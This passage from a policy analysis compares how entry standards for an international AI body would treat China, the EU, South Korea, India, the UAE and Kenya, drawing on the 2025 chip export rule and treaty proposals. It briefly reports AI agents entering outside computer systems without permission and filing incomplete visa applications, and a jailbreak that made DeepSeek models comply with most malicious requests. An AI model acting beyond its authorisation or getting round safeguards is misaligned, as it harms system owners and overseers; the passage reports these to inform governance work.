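The first tier was a list of named countries, which makes it a pure status condition. Israel and Singapore were not on it, though both became founding signatories of Pax Silica eleven months later. Canada was on it but was left out of Pax Silica. The two lists had different purposes, and the administration in Washington changed between them, but these countries' ability to protect chips cannot have changed much in eleven months.

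#### What data-centre operators had to do

A company could avoid some of the limits by becoming a "validated end user". Companies from the United States and the first tier could apply for a universal approval, which let them build in many countries. Companies from the second tier could apply for a national approval, but only if their government had reached an arrangement with the US government. A well-run company could therefore be refused because its government had no such arrangement.

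BIS set out the conditions in a long supplement to the rule. The main security terms were these:

| Condition | Kind | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls consistent with FedRAMP High | Form | The American programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies |
| A yearly audit by a firm that the FedRAMP office recognises | Form | The same programme |
| Parts of a Pentagon building standard, and no windows around the servers | Form | The Pentagon's design rules for rooms that hold secret material |
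| Compliance with American limits on investment in China, whatever the company's nationality | Form | A Treasury rule that had taken effect eleven days earlier |
| Guards or sensors, with a response within 15 minutes | Form, with a measurable result | Common security practice |
| Means to detect and defeat tampering, and to prevent seizure of the chips | Result | No single American rule |

The names of these terms show their American origin. A foreign operator needed controls consistent with a FedRAMP approval, though not the approval itself. But the auditor had to be a firm that had already certified an American cloud service at that level, and the supplement listed no foreign standard as an alternative. A French or Singaporean operator whose own government had approved it for secret data would still have had to go through the American process.

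One condition was designed quite differently. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The supplement told operators to find out how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through it in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined channel. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or a million million bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold would be

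10¹² bytes / (15.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

An operator could stay below that by any method. This condition specifies the harm and gives a figure to test it against, unlike most entry terms for AI.

Some of the requirements applied to American companies. Those with universal approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and the security terms covered their data centres too. But an export rule does not apply to a company that buys chips at home and uses them there, so a purely domestic operator did not have to follow any of the supplement. The rule left foreign customers free to use AI models over the internet, and would have restricted this only if the same limits applied to computers in the United States.

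#### What replaced it

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the department calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The text stayed in the regulations until a new rule repealing it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

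The new rule abolishes the tiers and the approvals for operators. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting in other countries the computing power that they cannot buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another embargoed country. That is the output of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI chip since 2023. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, but it no longer matters whether the building has windows.

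American export rules still use status, in another form, to decide who needs a licence, but being a "trusted partner" in Pax Silica does not confer that status. Washington released a new rule on 16 November, the day after Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the San Francisco declaration as its partners. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, although American-owned recipients in those countries are exempt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to the Emirates also need one, unless they involve only approved companies. Chip designers from Israel, another signatory, can't qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approval.

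### Certifying whole jurisdictions

The fullest proposal for an AI entry standard is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators. It would work in this order:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
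2. The organisation checks whether each jurisdiction's oversight meets them. It does not license companies or models, which remains the job of national regulators.
3. Members ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI went into making them.
4. Members can also stop exports of specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.
5. The organisation can make both trade restrictions a condition of certification.

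The last step would make the scheme spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's AI-related exports are worth 100 and that meeting the standard would cost it 30. If certified countries buy only 10 per cent of those exports, the country loses 10 by staying out and has no reason to join. Once they buy 40 per cent, it would lose 40, so it joins. It then has to close its own market to uncertified countries, which raises the pressure on them to join. This is the "go-it-alone power" that Gruber described, and it works as well for a badly designed standard as for a good one.

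Trager and colleagues borrow from three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments' supervision of airlines. The United States separately bars airlines from adding American routes if their home authority falls short of ICAO standards. Under the International Maritime Organization's treaties, ports can inspect and detain ships from any country, including countries that have not signed them. Trager and colleagues also take from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) the idea of reviewing a whole country and making trade with it harder if it fails.

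Under these models, very different groups would control the standard. The aviation organisation has 193 member states, which elect a council of 36, and two-thirds of the council can adopt a standard. Nearly every shipping nation belongs to the maritime body. The FATF is far smaller and works by consensus. Trager and colleagues expect governments to agree on the risks and the minimum standards, but leave open which governments. An AI body that began with a few rich countries would be much closer to the FATF, even if it modelled its audits on aviation's.

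The proposal doesn't name a founder's law to copy, so nobody can yet trace its terms to one. The pressure to copy would come at the second step, because it is easier to check whether a country has a regulator and a licensing statute than whether its AI is safe. An excluded country could at least invoke the WTO's shrimp rulings against the import ban, an option that an applicant refused by an ordinary club doesn't have.

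### Proposals since 2025

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier ideas and proposes a treaty. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would require close oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

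The proposal gives the institutes a much bigger job than the existing network does, and it builds the British and American model into its design. The aim of having competent auditors is sound, but the proposal could shut out a country that gives the work to another kind of agency, unless it defines auditors by what they must be able to do.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stricter terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute, an American group, expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that brings superintelligence closer. They would also track AI chips and place them where inspectors could check their use.

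No founder currently observes a limit like this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as much computing power to train as the limit would allow. The two leading founders would give up more than almost any later member, which reverses the usual pattern. That makes the standard hard to criticise as self-serving. It also helps explain the lack of political will for such an agreement, which Scher and colleagues concede.

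MacAskill and Hadshar use a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the international consortium that ran communications satellites from 1964. Any state in the International Telecommunication Union could join, a status condition that was easy to meet. But votes were allocated by investment, and the United States began with about 61 per cent of them. The Soviet Union met the condition but did not join. An AI project with the same structure could have generous entry terms and still be unacceptable to China because of how it allocated votes.

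### Which terms come from a founder's practice

The table sorts the terms by kind. It includes the duties of membership, because a state has to accept them to join.

| Arrangement | Status conditions | Form conditions | Result conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Adheres to the OECD Recommendation; can nominate experts | None | Plays a "proactive role" in responsible AI |
| Safety institutes' network | None published | None published | None published |
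| Council of Europe convention | Belongs to the Council, helped to negotiate, or has an invitation | Independent oversight of some kind | Protects rights, with a choice of means for private companies |
| Pax Silica | "Trusted partner" | None | "Fair market practices" |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2025 proposal) | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Chip rule of January 2025 | On the first-tier list, or home government has an arrangement with Washington | American security, audit and investment rules | Defeats tampering and seizure; slows theft of weights |
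| Trager and colleagues | None | Trade restrictions on uncertified jurisdictions | Oversight meets the minimum standard |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None | Audits under a network of safety institutes | None stated |
| Scher and colleagues | None | Bans on some research; tracked chips | No training above the limit |

Three sets of terms clearly come from what founders already did. GPAI's main condition is a text that most of its founders had signed a year earlier. The safety institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty are based on a type of body that Britain invented in 2023 and that the United States and others soon copied. The chip rule's security terms are nearly all American, including those on who may do the audit. The Council of Europe's accession procedure clearly comes from the Council's own usual practice, but it doesn't cover how an applicant should govern AI.

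The limits on training and the tracking of chips in Scher and colleagues' draft are each based on a harm rather than on any founder's practice. The same is true of the chip rule's six-month test for model weights.

Pax Silica is harder to classify because "trusted partner" does not describe a practice that a country could copy. Its terms therefore cannot exclude a country for having the wrong kind of AI agency, but they also give a refused country no specific requirement to cite if it contests the decision.

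Whether a standard matches its founders' existing practice seems to depend more on how detailed it is than on who wrote it. Diplomats who need many signatures have kept their terms short and vague, and those terms contain little of any country's domestic system. BIS needed no other government's consent and had to write conditions that an inspector could check in a particular building, so it used the manuals it already had. An AI body that began to certify countries or inspect data centres would need terms at least as precise, and its founders would probably use their own manuals too.

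## Which states terms modelled on US or UK AI practice would exclude

If American and British officials based an AI body's entry terms on their own practice, they would mostly be copying voluntary arrangements. Neither country has a national law that requires companies to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. The European Union and South Korea both have laws on such models, so terms based on the founders' practice could exclude a government with more legal power over AI companies than the founders have.

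### American practice in late 2026

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements that give the centre access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what a model could do if someone bypassed them.

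In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a separate scheme for models with strong hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross a classified threshold. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

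A secret threshold would make a poor entry condition because applicants could not tell whether they met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the order's domestic use. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

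The government has also used compulsion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The department relied on an export-control directive, so its authority came from trade law, not AI safety law.

State laws set the compute and revenue thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 probably took. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic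 risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds and allows 72 hours for incident reports.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

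Some American practice may soon change. In October, President Trump gave a new task force 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, and it is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Congress could also act, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Founders who copy American practice now might adopt arrangements that the United States is about to replace.

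### Where British practice differs

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It receives about £66 million a year, while Congress has usually given the American centre about $10 million. In late 2024 the two published the results of joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Britain has no statute on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build these models, but by late 2026 its government had not introduced a bill.

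| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published company safety frameworks | Required of large developers by California | Voluntary, under promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit |
| Compute threshold in law | 10²⁶ operations, in state laws | None |
| Outside audit | Promised by six companies in the accord | No general duty |
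| Reporting of AI incidents | Required by California | No duty specific to AI |

The US and UK have only government testing and published frameworks in common. If the founders required everything that either country does, the UK would not qualify. A standard limited to their shared practices would contain no legal duty.

### Six hypothetical conditions

No existing body uses the following conditions. Each turns an American or British practice into a rule for applicants:

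1. **Testing institute.** A government institute tests frontier models before release, under agreements with their developers.
2. **Company frameworks.** Companies that develop large models publish frameworks for managing severe risks.
3. **Compute threshold.** The law places safety duties on developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, or above a lower limit.
4. **Security standard.** Data centres that hold frontier models meet the American government's cloud-security standard, FedRAMP High, and use an auditor it recognises.
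5. **Outside audit.** Developers have an independent outsider check their safety controls.
6. **Incident reporting.** Developers must report serious AI incidents to the government within 15 days.

The next table applies these terms to five countries and the European Union. Each "fail" is followed by the reason: a missing protection, a different method, or no frontier model for the rule to cover. The ratings are judgements based on public rules, and an assessor with access to confidential records might change some of them.

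| Condition | China | EU | South Korea | India | UAE | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing institute | Fail: missing for dangerous capabilities | Fail: different method | Unclear | Fail: no frontier model | Fail: no frontier model | Fail: no frontier model |
| 2. Company frameworks | Fail: missing | Fail: partly a different method | Unclear: Naver has one | Fail: no frontier model | Unclear: G42 has one | Fail: no frontier model |
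| 3. Compute threshold | Fail: different method, with gaps | Pass | Pass | Fail: no frontier model | Fail: no frontier model | Fail: no frontier model |
| 4. Security standard | Fail: different method, hard to check | Fail: different method | Fail: different method | Fail: different method | Unclear: may pass at US-approved sites | Fail: no frontier model |
| 5. Outside audit | Fail: missing | Pass, with exceptions | Fail: different method | Fail: no frontier model | Unclear | Fail: no frontier model |
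| 6. Incident reporting | Unclear: covers cyber incidents | Pass | Unclear | Unclear: covers cyber incidents | Unclear | Unclear: covers cyber incidents |

The security condition does the least to separate safe states from unsafe ones. France, South Korea, India and Britain have their own approval schemes for government cloud services. Approval under one of these schemes would not replace an American audit, as under the American chip rule of January 2025.

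### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators can keep a service off the market until it passes, and hundreds of services have completed the process.

The assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot writes. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should decline.

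Those rates may be adequate for offensive remarks but would be far too low for help with a weapon. Suppose that a model refuses each forbidden question with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that someone who asks 20 of them gets at least one answer is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The assessment also doesn't systematically measure whether a model can find security flaws in software or help make a pathogen, both of which the American and British institutes test. A content review therefore can't substitute for a test of dangerous capabilities, and on this point China would fail the entry terms because it lacks a protection.

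Chinese institutions have also worked on these dangers. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published a framework with "red lines" that a model should not cross, though neither framework is binding. The laboratory has also tested Chinese and foreign models for several of these dangers.

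China can stop the release of an AI model but mostly uses that power to control content. The United States tests models for dangerous capabilities but has no general power to stop a release. If a condition required only an institute with voluntary agreements, the American arrangement would meet it, but China's compulsory power would not count.

On the compute threshold, China's method catches some things that the American one misses. The filing rule applies to public services of any size, whereas a compute threshold ignores a capable model that took little computing power to train. A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's active parameters (the numbers it uses for each piece of text) by the number of text pieces in its training data, and then by six. For V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, that gives

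6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3 was therefore about 30 times below California's threshold, although it was among the strongest openly available models of its time. The Chinese rule has the opposite gap, because a company that trains a very large model and uses it only internally does not have to file it.

#### What outsiders can check

A defender of strict entry terms could reply that nobody outside China can see how well its assessments work. Regulators do not publish the files, and a Chinese official's assurance is weaker evidence than a report others can examine. That is a reasonable ground for asking China for more evidence, but it applies to American testing too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency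 about the tests.

Outsiders can at least test many Chinese models directly, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others let anyone download them. In September 2025 the American centre published tests of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, but other researchers can repeat the tests on the same models. These results are better evidence of a safety problem than the lack of a published framework is.

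### How the AI Safety Index scores Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its summer 2026 index. A panel of seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. None of the three had published a safety framework.

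The institute anticipated the objection that its indicators favour American habits, so it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation for each area. This was meant to keep them from judging Chinese companies by the norms of places where companies regulate themselves and publish the documents. The Chinese companies still received low grades. Reviewers thought the companies' marks largely reflected their country's regulations, and described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the gravest risks.

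The gap between American and Chinese companies depends heavily on what an indicator measures. Converting the published letter grades to numbers and averaging them by country gives these rough figures:

| Area | Main evidence | Five American-owned companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside review | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | Published documents | 1.9 | 0.5 |
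| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents and safeguards | 1.5 | 1.4 |

US and Chinese companies perform almost equally on current harms, the area closest to results, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta and xAI. A body that admitted states based on their companies' documents would find a large gap between the United States and China, but the gap would nearly disappear if it looked at current harms instead.

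That comparison makes the Chinese companies look better than they should if the main concern is a future catastrophe. Reviewers said passing the benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality". The zero for risk assessment matters more, since that category covers whether anyone checked the models for dangerous abilities. But the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure using public evidence, so the companies may have run the tests without publishing them.

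Country averages also hide large differences within countries. xAI, an American company, scored 0.65 and ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. An entry condition that applies to states would treat xAI and Anthropic alike.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", a lower compute threshold than California's. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The law covers American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU as well as European ones.

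The EU would still fail the testing-institute condition as written, because its power to examine models comes from legislation and not from agreements with developers. This is the clearest risk of wrongful exclusion among the six states, since the condition is meant to ensure that governments can inspect models and the EU has the broadest published power to do so.

The British institute, however, has years of practice in testing models before release, while the Commission's enforcement powers are a few months old and mostly concern models already on the market. If the purpose is to find dangerous capabilities before the public gets access, assessors should look beyond the Commission's legal powers and ask which models it has examined, when, and what it found.

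Europe's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to give their company frameworks to the Commission, but not always to publish them in full. Publication lets researchers criticise a framework, while a regulator can see details in a confidential filing that a company would not publish. If an applicant uses confidential filing instead of publication, the founders could check this method by reading some of the files under a duty of secrecy.

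The European case is harder because of Mistral, France's leading AI developer. It had no published framework and came last in the index with 0.33, although the EU regulates AI more strictly than most governments. As in the FATF's reviews, a government may have good laws without getting good results. But the index's evidence was collected two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so it can't show whether those powers work.

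### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. South Korea also has an AI safety institute and belongs to the international network of such institutes.

Because these arrangements closely resemble the founders' own, South Korea would probably be the easiest of the six to admit. But its law may protect less than the resemblance suggests. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. When the law took effect, probably no Korean model was large enough for the compute rule to apply. Korea would fully meet a standard that required only a statute and a threshold,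 even though the duty might not yet bind any Korean company.

Korean developers report to a ministry instead of hiring an outside auditor. Either arrangement could work. A ministry has legal authority and does not depend on fees from the companies it oversees, but its officials may lack the skill to challenge the reports they receive.

### States that develop no frontier models

India, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya develop no frontier models, so most of their failures to meet such terms don't show how well they control dangerous AI. The largest version of Falcon, an Emirati model released in 2023, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a twenty-fifth of California's threshold, so a law with that threshold would not have covered it.

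India relies on voluntary guidelines and existing law. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Kenya requires operators of computer systems to report cyber attacks within 24 hours. Both deadlines are shorter than California's usual 15 days. The Indian and Kenyan rules would probably cover an AI agent breaking into a company's network, but they might not cover a model giving someone dangerous advice.

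The Emirates need a closer look because of their data centres. G42, an Emirati AI company, has published a safety framework, and the United States has demanded strict security in return for chips. Someone could steal frontier models from a state that hosts them, even if it trains none of its own, so a security condition makes sense there. Requiring pre-release testing makes little sense until the state has a model to release.

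There is a case for asking states where no one trains frontier models to prepare anyway, because a company could move its training to a country with no rules, and a government needs time to set up a competent institute. A body could handle this by making each duty depend on what a state hosts. Kenya, for example, could join now and agree to arrange testing before anyone trains a frontier model there. It would not have to pay for testers until then, and it would have a say in rules about systems that could affect its own networks.

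### Would the founders pass on results?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from American companies got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. MeriTalk also describes agents that submitted incomplete visa applications through a government website while their developer was testing them. The United States would fail a condition that barred members' models from acting on outside systems without authorisation.

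The incidents also show that meeting the form conditions guarantees little. Anthropic, which developed the agents that filed the visa applications, had a published framework, an agreement with the government's testing centre and the highest grade in the index. These would have helped its home country meet most of the six conditions.

It would be a mistake to conclude that American companies are less safe than others. They run some of the most capable agents in the world, and the public knows about the failures partly because companies disclosed them. Suppose that one country's developers run a million agent tests and five go wrong, while another country's run 10,000 and none does. The first country's observed rate is 5 per million. By the calculation used earlier for leaks of weapons technology, the second country's clean record is compatible with a rate of up to

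3 / 10,000 = 300 per million

A condition that punished every reported incident would favour countries that run few tests or keep quiet about them. It would be fairer to compare how often agents go wrong, how quickly developers notice, and whether they warn the people affected. Nobody can compare the United States and China this way today, because neither country publishes the number of tests.

The American founder might also struggle to meet a requirement that its institute be independent. Staff at the testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That does not prove anyone altered a result. But the EU would not recognise South Korea's data protection until Korea made its regulator more independent, and the founders of an AI body would have to decide whether they could meet a similar demand.

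A country could keep meeting the condition on company frameworks while its companies removed the promises that made those frameworks useful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

### Two conditions rewritten

The testing-institute condition could become a result condition:

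> People independent of the developer test a frontier model from the member's territory for an agreed list of dangerous capabilities before its public release. If they find one, the model is not released until someone has shown that the safeguards work.

A British institute, an EU office, a Chinese laboratory or a hired foreign team could all do this work. A state with no frontier developer would pass without building anything. The members would need three kinds of evidence:

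- a list of every frontier model released in the past two years, with the dates of its tests and its release
- the test reports, which other members' experts could read in confidence
- the results of a blind trial, in which the testers receive models with hidden dangerous abilities and have to find them

The blind trial matters most, because a government can produce a long report from a poor test. If the testers find the hidden ability in all of 14 independent trials, the members can be 95 per cent confident that the testers would find at least about 81 per cent of similar abilities (0.05^(1/14)). Preparing the models safely would be expensive, and testers might still miss a danger that nobody had thought to plant. The founders' institutes should take the same trial, since nobody knows how they would score.

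Public release dates are easy to check, but internal use is harder to verify. The index reports that external testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad internal use. If the harm can begin before public release, as the incidents of 2026 suggest, the condition should apply from the first broad internal use. OpenAI's practice would then have failed the condition, and other American companies' practice might have failed it too.

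The reporting condition could be rewritten in a similar way:

> When a model from the member's territory acts on an outside system without permission, its developer notices, stops it and warns the system's owner within 72 hours. The other members learn of it soon enough to protect their own systems.

This standard leaves open which agency receives the report and whether an AI law, a cyber law or a licence requires it. Members could test it with unannounced exercises, measuring the time from a staged incident to its detection and from detection to the warning. They would also want to know how many real incidents developers miss.

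One way to estimate that is to compare two separate lists. Suppose that developers report 20 incidents in a year and the owners of affected systems independently report 10, of which 8 are on both lists. Developers have then caught 8 of the 10 incidents that owners noticed. If they catch the same share of all incidents, the total is about

20 × 10 / 8 = 25

The two lists together contain 22 incidents, so about three more probably went unreported. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. But both are likely to include spectacular incidents and miss quiet ones, so the true number is probably higher.

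India and Kenya could start supplying the owners' list under their existing cyber-reporting rules. China requires most network operators to report larger cyber incidents within four hours, but it would have to share those records with other governments, including the United States, which would have to share its own with China. Neither is likely to do so without limits on what the other can learn about its networks. Independent staff could match the two lists and give members only the totals and any warning another country needed.
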